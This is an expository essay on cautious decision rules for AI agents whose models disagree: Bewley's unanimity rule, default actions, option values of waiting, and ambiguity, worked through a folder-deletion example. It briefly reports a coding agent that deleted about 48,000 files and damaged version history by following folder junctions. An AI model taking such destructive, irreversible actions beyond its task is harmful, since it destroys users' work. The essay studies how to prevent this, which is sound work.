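# Waiting, testing and reversible steps as defaults for an AI agent whose models disagree

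## Agents that act only when all their models agree

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a task, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. It has to choose without knowing everything that affects the outcome. In standard decision theory, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, uses those probabilities to calculate the average payoff of every available action, and takes the action with the highest average. This method requires a single set of probabilities, but limited evidence is often consistent with many different sets.

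Economists, and more recently AI safety researchers, have studied a more cautious agent for such cases. It considers every assignment of probabilities that its evidence has not ruled out, and it departs from a default course only if doing so looks better under all of them. The default is usually to do nothing. Such an agent will not risk a company's data on one contested guess. But it may do nothing most of the time, because when the set is wide, at least one assignment will nearly always favor the default, and inaction has drawbacks too. This explains the interest in options between full action and permanent inaction: waiting, checking first, or taking a step that somebody can undo.

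### Bewley's rule

The economist Truman Bewley gave this kind of caution its standard form in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 discussion paper from Yale's Cowles Foundation that was not published in a journal until 2002. The paper makes precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where a person knows the odds, and uncertainty, where the odds themselves are in doubt.

Bewley removed one axiom, completeness, from the usual theory. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Without it, a person may also have no ranking of the two, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a dollar to the salary, while someone who cannot rank them will usually still be unable to after the extra dollar.

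Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, summarise what Bewley proved. Take a person whose preferences may be incomplete but satisfy the other standard axioms. Then there is one scale of payoffs, and a family of probability distributions, such that the person strictly prefers one option to another exactly when its expected payoff is higher under every distribution in the family. If the preferences happen to be complete, the family shrinks to a single distribution and ordinary expected utility returns. Write g for the status quo, f for the alternative, h for a full description of the relevant facts, u(f, h) for what f pays if h is true, and C for the family. Then f replaces g if and only if

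$$\sum_h p(h)\,u(f,h) \;>\; \sum_h p(h)\,u(g,h) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } C.$$

The literature calls C a credal set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as a closed and convex set of distributions. A convex set also contains every mixture of any two of its members. These mixtures don't make agreement harder to reach, because an option that beats another under two distributions also beats it under any mixture of them. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls the criterion the unanimity rule and describes a panel of experts, each with a different probability distribution, who must all agree before the group ranks anything.

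The formula has the same p on both sides, so the agent compares the two options under one distribution at a time. A distribution under which f does badly does not count against f if g does worse. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a stricter criterion, under which f's worst case must be better than g's best case. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that under this sort of test an existing policy can fail to qualify even as a replacement for itself. The stricter criterion coincides with the formula when g is worth the same whatever is true.

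Petrik and colleagues built a machine-learning counterpart of the unanimity rule. It is for a firm or hospital that already has a policy in use, a simulator of its business, and a known bound on the simulator's errors. The method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the current one, where the worst case is taken across every version of the world within the error bound. Keeping the current policy gives a gain of zero, so the chosen policy can't do worse if the error bound holds. The new policy departs from the current one where the simulator is accurate and follows it elsewhere. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method is unlikely to exist, so they also give an approximation. In one of their small examples, each of two actions gains 1 in a different version of the world and 0 in the other. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing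 between them with a fair coin toss gives an expected gain of one half in both versions.

When f does better under some distributions and worse under others, the formula gives the agent no preference, but the agent still has to do something. Bewley therefore added an inertia assumption: there is a status quo, and the decision maker accepts an alternative only if it is preferable to the status quo. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that without this assumption, a person with incomplete preferences could make a series of choices that are inconsistent with one another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes people who instead narrow the choice to the options that nothing else beats, then pick among those by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. Randomness seems a poor way to settle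 a disagreement when an agent has permission to delete things, and inertia at least makes the outcome predictable.

### Hypotheses and models

Writers on this subject use "theory", "model" and "hypothesis" almost interchangeably, which causes confusion. Here, a hypothesis is one complete description of the relevant part of the world. A model is a probability distribution over hypotheses that the agent's evidence does not rule out. Each p in Bewley's formula is a model (Echenique and colleagues call it a theory), and C is the agent's plausible set, the set of all models it still takes seriously.

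Some AI safety proposals use hypotheses instead. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines an AI that keeps track of every explanation compatible with its data and rejects an action if any plausible explanation predicts major harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop the idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory that fits the data, and one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' forecasts is risky because the correct member may be in the minority. The highest forecast of harm cannot be lower than the correct member's, so it gives a safe upper bound on the probability of harm. Each theory in that paper is a probability distribution over observations. It still counts as a hypothesis, because it is a single account of how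 the world works, even though it includes chance. The agent's probabilities over all the theories together make up one model.

The distinction matters most when an agent is deciding whether to check something before acting. A model is settled if it puts all its probability on one hypothesis. Under a settled model, there is nothing left to find out. Someone certain that a folder is rubbish and someone certain that it is precious disagree about whether to delete it, but both think checking it would be wasted effort. Only someone who gives some weight to both possibilities expects the check to make a difference.

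### The choice of default

Under the unanimity rule, an agent keeps to its default whenever its models disagree. If it treats a wide range of models as plausible, they disagree most of the time, so the choice of default determines most of the agent's behaviour.

Doing nothing is the common choice, but there are others. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) surveys reference points in the safety literature, including an agent that takes a "no-op" action, an agent that does no optimisation, and an agent that always hands the decision to a human, which Kosoy proposed in 2021. The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) can also defer to a mentor. Petrik and colleagues start from a firm's existing policy.

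Stopping is generally safe for a cleaning robot, but for a car on a highway it probably means a crash, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) observes. The same danger exists in any task that needs continuous control. A bad default can also make other harmful actions look acceptable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers a method that penalises an agent for harm beyond what would have happened had it stopped acting. If the agent is driving on a winding road, stopping leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The unanimity rule has the same weakness. If the default is a crash, almost any manoeuvre is better under every model, so the rule blocks very few of them.

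Three kinds of intermediate action might do better. The agent can wait, which keeps the choice open until it knows more. It can probe, which means acting mainly to learn something, for example through an inspection, a dry run or a question to a person. Or it can take a reversible step, which someone has the ability and permission to undo at a stated cost and within a stated time. Any of these could be the default when the agent's models disagree. Alternatively, doing nothing could remain the default, and an intermediate action would have to beat it under every model, like any other candidate. This second test is harder to pass, but it doesn't require prior agreement about which fallback is safe.

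### The folder example

In September 2026 SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described how a coding agent accidentally deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes while rebuilding a test environment. The agent treated junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery.

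The running example is a simpler decision of the same kind. An agent clearing space on a shared drive finds a folder. Deleting it has a value of +10 if the folder is disposable and −100 if it holds results that colleagues share. Let q be a model's probability that the folder is disposable. The agent's evidence is poor, so its plausible set contains every q from 0.10 to 0.95.

It has four alternatives to deleting at once:

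- Doing nothing pays 0.
- Moving the folder to a recoverable bin pays +9 if the folder is disposable and −2 if colleagues have to get it back.
- Inspecting the folder costs 0.1 and reveals the truth, after which the agent deletes the folder or leaves it alone.
- Waiting a day reveals the truth unaided, but the delay cuts the gain from deletion from 10 to 8.

The expected payoff of deletion is 10q − 100(1 − q), which simplifies to 110q − 100. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

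| Option | If disposable | If shared results | Expected payoff | At q = 0.10 | At q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete now | +10 | −100 | 110q − 100 | −89 | +4.5 |
| Move to bin | +9 | −2 | 11q − 2 | −0.9 | +8.45 |
| Inspect, then decide | +9.9 | −0.1 | 10q − 0.1 | +0.9 | +9.4 |
| Wait, then decide | +8 | 0 | 8q | +0.8 | +7.6 |

Every expected payoff is linear in q, so an option that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it everywhere in between. The last two columns are therefore enough to apply the rule.

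The rule correctly rejects deletion, which is better than doing nothing only under models with q above about 0.91. More surprisingly, it also rejects the bin, which can lose at most 2 and is better than doing nothing under every model with q above about 0.18. The rule ignores how many models an action is better under, and by how much, so the few models with lower q are enough to block the bin.

An agent that follows Bewley's rule inspects the folder, because inspection beats every other option under every model in the set. It beats doing nothing by at least 0.9, deletion by at least 4.9 and the bin by at least 0.95. Waiting is the closest alternative. It also beats doing nothing under every model, and inspection's lead over it is 2q − 0.1, which is only 0.1 at the pessimistic end.

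The table also illustrates the case for inertia. Suppose an agent without inertia plans to wait. Its models disagree about whether the bin would be better, so it can switch to the bin. They also disagree about whether doing nothing would be better than the bin, so it can switch again. It then ends up doing nothing, which all its models rank below waiting.

With the same beliefs, payoffs and rule, changing the default can lead to the folder being deleted. Suppose a nightly clean-up job will delete the folder unless the agent steps in, so that deletion is now the default, and the agent can only step in or stand aside. Under models with q above 0.91, letting the deletion happen is the better choice, so the models don't unanimously support stepping in, and the folder is deleted. If the agent can again bin the folder, wait or inspect, the change of default no longer affects the outcome, because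 each of these actions beats deletion under every model, and inspection is still the best of them. In this example, adding an easy check therefore does more good than debating the default.

All this depends on q staying away from 0 and 1. If we add the settled model with q = 0, under which the folder certainly holds shared results, inspection is worth −0.1 in that model because of its fee, while doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent no longer inspects. Bengio's veto would still allow the inspection, because it blocks only actions that cause major harm, and a loss of 0.1 is minor. In this respect, a rule that compares each action with a default is more demanding than one that only screens for disasters.

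A separate worry is that the rule uses the same range of q whatever the stakes, so multiplying every payoff in the table by a thousand does not change its verdicts. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) objects to this feature of Bewley's theory. In Hill's example, someone has seen fifteen draws from an urn of black and white balls, nine of them black. A bet that pays 15 on black and loses 10 on white seems acceptable on that evidence. The same bet with stakes of 1.5 million and 1 million does not obviously seem so, yet Bewley's axioms require a person who prefers the first bet to no bet to prefer the second as well. Hill proposes that a person should rely on a belief only when their confidence in it matches the stakes. For the agent, this would mean using a wider range of q for a folder of patient records than for a folder of scratch files, even if the evidence about the two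 were equally good.

A range can also be too narrow because the correct hypothesis is missing, and adjusting for stakes does not fix that. The agent in the September accident treated the junctions as ordinary folders. If it had no other hypothesis, its models could not have disagreed about this, and the unanimity rule would have allowed the deletion. Bengio considers missing hypotheses the serious danger for a cautious AI, and spurious ones a lesser problem that mostly makes it forgo some useful actions. The bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove also hold only if the true theory had a nonzero probability at the start.

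In the folder example, inspection takes almost no effort, always reveals the truth, and cannot itself damage anything. Waiting would still be better than inspection under any model with q below 0.05, as would doing nothing with q below 0.01 and immediate deletion with q above 0.999. The later sections test how far inspection's success depends on these numbers.

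## Waiting as a way to keep a choice open

Waiting is the simplest intermediate action, because the agent leaves the folder alone and decides later. On the first day this looks the same as doing nothing, but the agent can still choose on the second day, when it may know more. Economists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1970s, mostly using forests and wilderness as examples.

### A choice in two periods

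Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper of the same year, found a flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An analyst advising on whether to clear a forest would estimate the expected benefits of clearing it and of keeping it, and recommend the option with the larger benefit. This treats the decision as one that can only be made now, although an owner who keeps the forest can still clear it next year and only clearing is irreversible.

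The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of an owner deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. The owner knows what farming would earn but won't learn the forest's ecological value until the second period. Keeping the forest pays 320 in total if that value turns out to be high and 60 if it turns out to be low, while clearing it late pays 140 either way. An owner who waits can decide after learning the value, and so gets 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. An owner who promised at the start to preserve the forest forever would get only 60 in the bad case, and one who cleared it at once would have no forest left in the good case.

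Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the general reasoning in a two-period model. Four quantities are enough to follow it, each of them an expected payoff under a single model:

- A is the payoff from taking the irreversible action now.
- N is the payoff from never taking it.
- P is the payoff from postponing the decision and then making it with no new information.
- L is the payoff from postponing the decision and then making it after learning the truth.

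Write u(h) for what the action pays if the agent takes it late and hypothesis h is true, and set the payoff from not acting to zero. Then

$$P=\max\{0,\;E[u(h)]\}, \qquad L=E[\max\{0,\;u(h)\}].$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. In P, the agent makes one choice to cover every hypothesis. In L, it finds out which hypothesis is true and then picks the better option. Under every hypothesis, the informed choice is at least as good as the fixed one, so L is never below P. The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general version of this inequality.

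In the folder example, the agent's most optimistic model has q = 0.95. Under this model, the earlier payoffs give A = 4.5, N = 0 and L = 7.6. If the day passes and the agent learns nothing, deletion has a payoff of 8 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, which averages 2.6. That is still better than leaving the folder alone, so P = 2.6.

### Two option values

Economists have two measures of what waiting is worth, and they often mix them up. The quasi-option value, from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and later Michael Hanemann, is L − P. It is the value of learning, given that the agent has already decided to wait. The other measure comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment, which compares a chance to invest with a financial option. A firm that invests uses up its option to invest later, so the value of that option is part of what the investment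 costs. In Traeger's version, the Dixit-Pindyck value is

$$\max\{A,\,L\}-\max\{A,\,N\}.$$

The value of being able to wait is the best the agent can do when it may wait, minus the best it can do when it must choose now or never.

At q = 0.95 the quasi-option value is 7.6 − 2.6 = 5.0. This is the expected loss that the news prevents, a 5% chance of losing 100. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 7.6 − 4.5 = 3.1. The two values differ by 1.9, the expected loss from delay. Waiting a day reduces any gain from deletion by 2, and under this model there is a 95% chance of a gain. Traeger notes that Mensink and Requate, who showed in 2005 that the two values differ, called this difference the "pure postponement value", which is −1.9 here.

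The two values vary a good deal with q:

| q | Delete now (A) | Wait, learn nothing (P) | Wait and learn (L) | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −89 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | −45 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.97 | 6.7 | 4.76 | 7.76 | 3.0 | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 6.92 | 7.92 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last two rows are outside the agent's plausible set, but they show two easy mistakes. At q = 0.99 the quasi-option value is positive, but the agent should still delete the folder now because waiting would leave it about 1 worse off. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found a confusion of this kind in an article by the economist A. Myrick Freeman. They reply that the net benefit of waiting can be negative even though quasi-option value can't.

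At q = 0.97 the error goes the other way. Deleting now is worth 6.7, more than the quasi-option value of 3.0, so an agent that weighed it only against the lost chance to learn would delete. But waiting is worth more, at 7.76. The agent has overlooked that it can still delete tomorrow, which is worth 4.76 even without any news. Traeger calls this value, P − N, the simple option value. Acting now is right only if A − N exceeds the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value.

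The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use. If it is positive, the agent should wait, and if it is zero, the ordinary now-or-never comparison gives a correct answer. However, the names are not used consistently in the literature. The OECD chapter's final definition of quasi-option value describes what Traeger calls the Dixit-Pindyck value.

The unanimity rule compares waiting with a fixed default, so neither measure is quite right for an agent that follows it. The Dixit-Pindyck value compares waiting with the best immediate choice, which is deletion under the most optimistic models and inaction under the rest. If the default is to do nothing, the relevant quantity is L − N, or 8q in this example. At q = 0.95 that is 7.6, the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value.

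An agent could also count the same benefit twice. Arrow and Fisher presented quasi-option value as a kind of tax on development that would lead a planner who ignored future learning to the right decision. Fisher and Hanemann stress that it corrects an incomplete analysis and is not a separate benefit of preservation. An agent that values waiting at 8q has already allowed for what it will do after it learns the truth. If it then added a bonus for keeping its options open, it would wait too often.

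The size of these values in practice is uncertain. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation they implicitly required for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for better water quality. Such different results suggest that an agent can't rely on a standard premium for waiting and has to estimate it case by case.

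### When waiting is worth it

The argument for waiting assumes that nobody can undo the action. If colleagues could restore a deleted folder instantly and without loss, deleting now would be worth 10q and waiting 8q, so waiting would waste a day. Most real cases fall in between. The OECD chapter notes that a secondary forest may grow back where a primary one stood, but with different ecological features. The recoverable bin is a similar partial remedy. Using it is worth 11q − 2, which beats waiting under every model with q above two thirds. At q = 0.95, the bin is worth 8.45 and waiting 7.6, so the bin reduces the Dixit-Pindyck value of waiting under that model from 3.1 to zero.

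Arrow and Fisher themselves said that an irreversible action may still be the right one, because irreversibility only lowers its benefits, which the decision maker weighs against the costs as usual.

The agent must also expect to learn something by waiting. Suppose it asks the folder's owner and waits a day for an answer. Let r be the probability that the owner replies in that time, and assume that silence tells the agent nothing. At q = 0.95, waiting is worth 2.6 + 5r, which exceeds the 4.5 from deleting now only if r is above 0.38. A busy colleague may not be that likely to reply, and the agent may not have a good estimate of r.

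A reply is useful only if it could change the decision. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, proves this for a model of resource extraction. The prospect of news affects today's choice only if some possible messages would lead the decision maker to keep extracting and others would lead them to stop. An agent that waits for a log showing when the folder was created gains nothing if it would delete the folder whatever the date. And if an agent puts off every doubtful deletion until tomorrow while nobody looks at the files, it is in effect choosing not to delete them.

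The information also has to arrive without the agent taking the irreversible action. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, where only development produces the information. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where somebody has to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. Economists also distinguish passive learning, which happens as time passes, from active learning, which requires the decision maker to do something. Under fully dependent learning, L equals P and the quasi-option value is zero. The case for at least some development becomes stronger, as Freeman and, separately, Miller and Lad had argued. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* also studies the case where only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

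In the folder example, the equivalent is a shared drive with no logs and no known owner, where the agent can find out whether anyone needs the files only by deleting some and seeing if anyone complains. How bad this is depends on how much it has to delete. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals everything. Suppose that deleting 1% of the folder does so, and that gains and losses are proportional to the amount deleted. If the folder is disposable, the agent gains 0.1 today and 7.92 tomorrow. If it holds shared results, the agent loses 1. At q = 0.95, deleting 1% first is worth about 7.57, almost as much as waiting would be if the information arrived without deleting anything. At q = 0.10, it is worth about −0.10, so doing nothing is better under the most pessimistic models, and the unanimity rule blocks the deletion.

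Fisher and Hanemann doubt that dependent learning is common in environmental decisions. The main uncertainty there is usually about what development would destroy, and research can reduce it while the land stays intact. The same seems true of most digital files, which the agent can usually open and read. Reading the folder takes time and resources, so the agent has to compare it with waiting, and reading is better under every model in the agent's set.

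Waiting can close some options while it keeps others open. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait for better science, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites Charles Kolstad's observation that a society which builds pollution controls and then learns that the damage is low can't instantly get rid of the equipment. Neither acting nor waiting keeps every option open, so the decision maker has to put a value on what each would lose.

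Suppose the shared drive is nearly full, and there is a probability f that a colleague's overnight job will crash for lack of space, an outcome worth −20. Waiting at q = 0.95 is then worth 7.6 − 20f, and deleting at once is better if f is above about 0.155. The risk of a crash doesn't change how waiting compares with doing nothing, because both leave the drive full. An agent that compares waiting only with doing nothing would never notice that waiting had become more dangerous than deleting.

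### When the agent can commit by degrees

So far the agent has deleted either the whole folder or none of it, apart from the 1% test. Many decisions allow anything in between, such as how much of a budget to spend today. An agent that expects better information tomorrow should, it seems, commit less today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines the effect as holding when expecting better rather than worse information moves today's best choice closer to the most flexible position, or at least no further from it.

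Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. The effect can fail when choices are continuous and payoffs are curved. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for Henry's result in a laboratory experiment on people's portfolio and investment decisions.

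Larry Epstein gave the standard test in 1980. Let x be the amount the agent commits today, and let J(x, p) be its expected payoff if it holds beliefs p tomorrow and then chooses as well as it can. The test depends on the slope of J with respect to x, which is how much one more unit of commitment today adds to the payoff. If this slope is a concave function of p, better information leads the agent to commit the same amount or less today, and if it is convex, the same amount or more. This is because better information spreads out the beliefs the agent might hold tomorrow, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average.

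The folder passes the test. Let x be the fraction the agent deletes today, again with gains and losses in proportion, and let q′ be tomorrow's probability that the folder is disposable. The slope is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = (110q'-100)-\max\{0,\;108q'-100\}.$$

The slope rises steeply with q′ until q′ reaches about 0.93 and then almost levels off, so it is concave in q′. If the agent will learn nothing new, q′ stays at 0.95 and the slope is +1.9, so the agent should delete everything today. If the agent will learn the truth, q′ becomes 1 with probability 0.95, giving a slope of 2, or 0 with probability 0.05, giving a slope of −100. The average slope is then −3.1, so the agent should delete nothing today. Ignoring signs, 1.9 is the cost of delay and 3.1 is the Dixit-Pindyck value, as before.

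Epstein also found a case where the intuition fails. A person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and learns the return on second-period savings just before choosing how much to save in that period. Saving more at the start is more flexible, because it leaves more to allocate once the return is known. Yet someone who strongly prefers steady spending will save less at the start if they expect to learn the return. Narain and colleagues explain that the information will help this person divide their money better between the later periods, so they can afford to spend more in the first, and they do so to keep their spending steady.

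Gollier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a product that might turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on total consumption over time. If society expects better science later, it can put off some of its sacrifices until it knows how large they need to be, which favors consuming more now. But planning to adjust later also exposes society to more risk in the future, and it may want to prepare for that by consuming less now. The second effect is larger only if prudence, the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. That condition is plausible but quite restrictive, so the prospect of more research does not automatically support precaution today.

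Narain and colleagues think the exceptions are rare. They argue that the condition in Gollier and colleagues' paper is sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so the effect can hold even when the condition fails. They also reinterpret another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm buys equipment before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information can make the firm buy either more equipment or less, which Epstein took as an exception to the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that the more flexible choice is sometimes to buy more equipment and sometimes to buy less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. They measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce, and by that measure the effect holds. The measure is reasonable for a firm, but the result depends heavily on it.

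They accept that the savings example is a real exception. In their simulations, it comes from the preference for steady spending, not from risk aversion. They consider it unusual because most project evaluations simply add up benefits over time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more direct condition: the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision maker becomes more flexible.

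The folder fits the standard case because a gain on one file makes up for an equal loss on another. An agent that must keep a service running every day is closer to the savings example, because excellent service on Tuesday does not make up for an outage on Monday. So even if the agent will have better information on Tuesday, that alone does not show that it should hold back resources on Monday.

### Doubt as a reason to leave options open

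In all these arguments, the agent should wait because it expects to learn something. Under a simpler rule, it would wait whenever it is unsure. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018) calls this an intrinsic reason to defer, because it depends only on the decision maker's attitude to the options available at the time. By that account, Bewley's inertia assumption is also a form of deferral, to the status quo.

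Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study a rule they call Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Their model is about choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will pick later. Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, gives the example of someone who doesn't know what the weather will be and might prefer having both sunscreen and an umbrella available to having only one. Economists say that someone has a preference for flexibility if they never consider a menu worse after an option is added. Not everyone has this preference. For example, a person on a diet may choose a restaurant because it doesn't serve dessert.

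The person in Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's model has two rankings of menus. One describes their actual choices and is complete, while the other describes their considered judgment and may have gaps. Under Cautious Deferral, the person chooses to keep their options open when their judgment leaves them in doubt. The paper also makes two standard assumptions: continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference, and independence, which requires a ranking of two menus to stay the same when a lottery mixes both with the same third menu. Under these assumptions, any indecisiveness forces a preference for flexibility across all menus, so the person can never prefer a smaller menu, even in cases unrelated to the original doubt.

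A rough argument helps explain why one small doubt could have such wide consequences. Suppose a person has a small doubt in one case and clearly prefers to bind themselves in another. Consider lotteries that mix this second case with one in which they prefer flexibility. As the proportions change, the advantage of binding shrinks gradually towards zero. Just before it disappears, the person still chooses binding, but the advantage is so small that their judgment is in doubt. Cautious Deferral then requires them to leave their options open, which contradicts that choice. So a person who follows Cautious Deferral cannot have both the doubt and the clear preference for binding.

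An AI agent can have good reasons to limit its own options. Before a clean-up, for example, it might give up its permission to delete anything outside a scratch directory. Such a restriction could have protected the live working files in the September accident. But giving up a permission shrinks the agent's menu of options. If the agent follows Cautious Deferral under Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's assumptions and is undecided about anything, it will never strictly prefer to do this. So a rule that sounds cautious about deleting files also favors keeping the permission to delete them. We can avoid this by dropping the independence or continuity assumption, or by applying the rule only to actions on the files and letting people decide the agent's permissions.

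Koida links indecision and flexibility even more closely, and assumes from the start that people never prefer to bind themselves. In this theory, adding an option makes a menu strictly better exactly when no existing option or random mixture of existing options is at least as good under the person's incomplete ranking. Koida proves that a single set of possible future tastes explains both why the person is undecided now and why they value a larger menu. The folder agent is unsure about facts, not tastes, but the same test applies by analogy. If the agent can only delete the folder or leave it, adding the bin improves the menu, because under some models the bin beats both options and any mixture of them. If the agent can already inspect the folder, adding the bin doesn't improve the menu, because inspection is better under every model in its set.

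Indecision can also make a person want fewer options. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (2012) describes a person who prefers menus with fewer options they can't rank, because they dislike having to choose between them and fear picking the one that will turn out worst. Whether keeping options open helps depends largely on whether the doubt will clear up before the choice has to be made. Someone deciding between sunscreen and an umbrella benefits from having both if they will see the weather before leaving the house. If they have to pick one the night before, they still face the same difficult choice and have longer to worry about it.

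Unlike the unanimity rule, Cautious Deferral favors waiting even when the agent has no prospect of learning anything. Suppose the agent expects no news about the folder. Waiting is then worth exactly as much as doing nothing under every model with q below about 0.93, so the unanimity rule gives the agent no reason to prefer waiting. An agent that followed Cautious Deferral would still keep the decision open, and could be putting it off months later.

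## Waiting when the odds themselves are unknown

So far, the agent has known the exact probability r that the folder's owner would reply within a day, and at q = 0.95 it waited if r was above 0.38. An agent in an unfamiliar workplace doesn't know r. Economists call this ambiguity, the kind of uncertainty that Knight contrasted with risk. More ambiguity can strengthen, weaken or reverse the case for waiting, whereas more risk usually strengthens it, because someone who waits can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones.

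Most research on this question assumes a worst-case rule rather than the unanimity rule. An agent following the worst-case rule finds each action's lowest expected payoff across the plausible set, then picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard axioms in 1989. Because the rule reduces every action to one number, the agent can compare them all and needs no default.

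### Looking for a job and building a factory

An unemployed worker receives wage offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each. The lowest wage the worker would accept is the reservation wage. *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2001) shows that the reservation wage rises, and the worker searches longer, when risk increases, meaning that the wages on offer spread out around the same average. The reservation wage falls when ambiguity increases, meaning that the worker becomes less confident about how wages are distributed. This is because the current offer is a known sum, and a worker who dislikes ambiguity places a lower value on the unknown offers that might follow.

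A year later the same two economists found that ambiguity makes a firm more likely to wait. In Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, a firm owns a patent and must decide when to build the factory that would use it. In their two-period example, with illustrative numbers and no interest, the factory costs 100 and earns 40 this year if the firm builds now. Next year it earns 160 in a boom or 40 in a slump. A firm that waits gives up this year's 40, but it can build next year if there is a boom and not build if there is a slump. With a boom probability of p, building now is worth 120p − 20 and waiting is worth 60p.

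| Situation | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 40 | 30 | Build |
| More risk: next year earns 190 or 10, p = 0.5 | 40 | 45 | Wait |
| More ambiguity: p between 0.25 and 0.75, worst case | 10 | 15 | Wait |

Risk and ambiguity both lead this firm to wait, but for different reasons. More risk raises the value of the patent from 40 to 45, because a firm that waits gets the better boom and avoids the worse slump. More ambiguity lowers the patent's value from 40 to 15. The firm now assumes the worst case, p = 0.25, which reduces the value of building by 30 but the value of waiting by only 15, since a firm that hasn't built loses nothing in a slump. *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* (Ferrari, Li and Riedel, 2020) shows that, under the same worst-case rule, ambiguity also makes a firm that can expand gradually invest less in total.

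Nishimura and Ozaki explain why the worker and the firm react in opposite ways. A worker who accepts a job stops facing the uncertainty of the search, whereas a firm that builds a factory starts facing the uncertainty of the market. Dislike of ambiguity therefore leads the worker to accept and the firm to wait.

### Whether continuing or stopping is more ambiguous

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, fit both results into one model. In each period, an agent can stop for good and receive Ω(x), where x is the current state of the world. Or it can continue, receive π(x) for now, and face the same choice next period. If β is the weight it gives to next period's payoffs and x′ is next period's state, the value of its position is

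$$V(x)=\max\Big\{\Omega(x),\;\; \pi(x)+\beta\,\min_{Q}\,E_Q[V(x')]\Big\},$$

where the minimum is over all the probability distributions Q that it considers plausible. In this version only continuing is ambiguous. A wider set of distributions can lower the second term but not the first, so the agent stops sooner. If the payoff from stopping is ambiguous as well, Ω(x) contains a minimum of its own. Ambiguity then lowers both terms, and the effect on timing depends on which one falls further.

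In their numerical example, an investor can buy a project for 145. The project is worth 100 today and rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and the discount factor β is 0.2. If the project rises to 150 in the first period, buying it then earns 5. If the probability of another rise is one half, waiting offers an even chance of buying a project worth 225 at a profit of 80. That chance is worth 8 after discounting, so the investor waits. If the probability could be either one half or one quarter, the worst-case rule uses one quarter, so waiting is worth only 4 and the investor buys at once.

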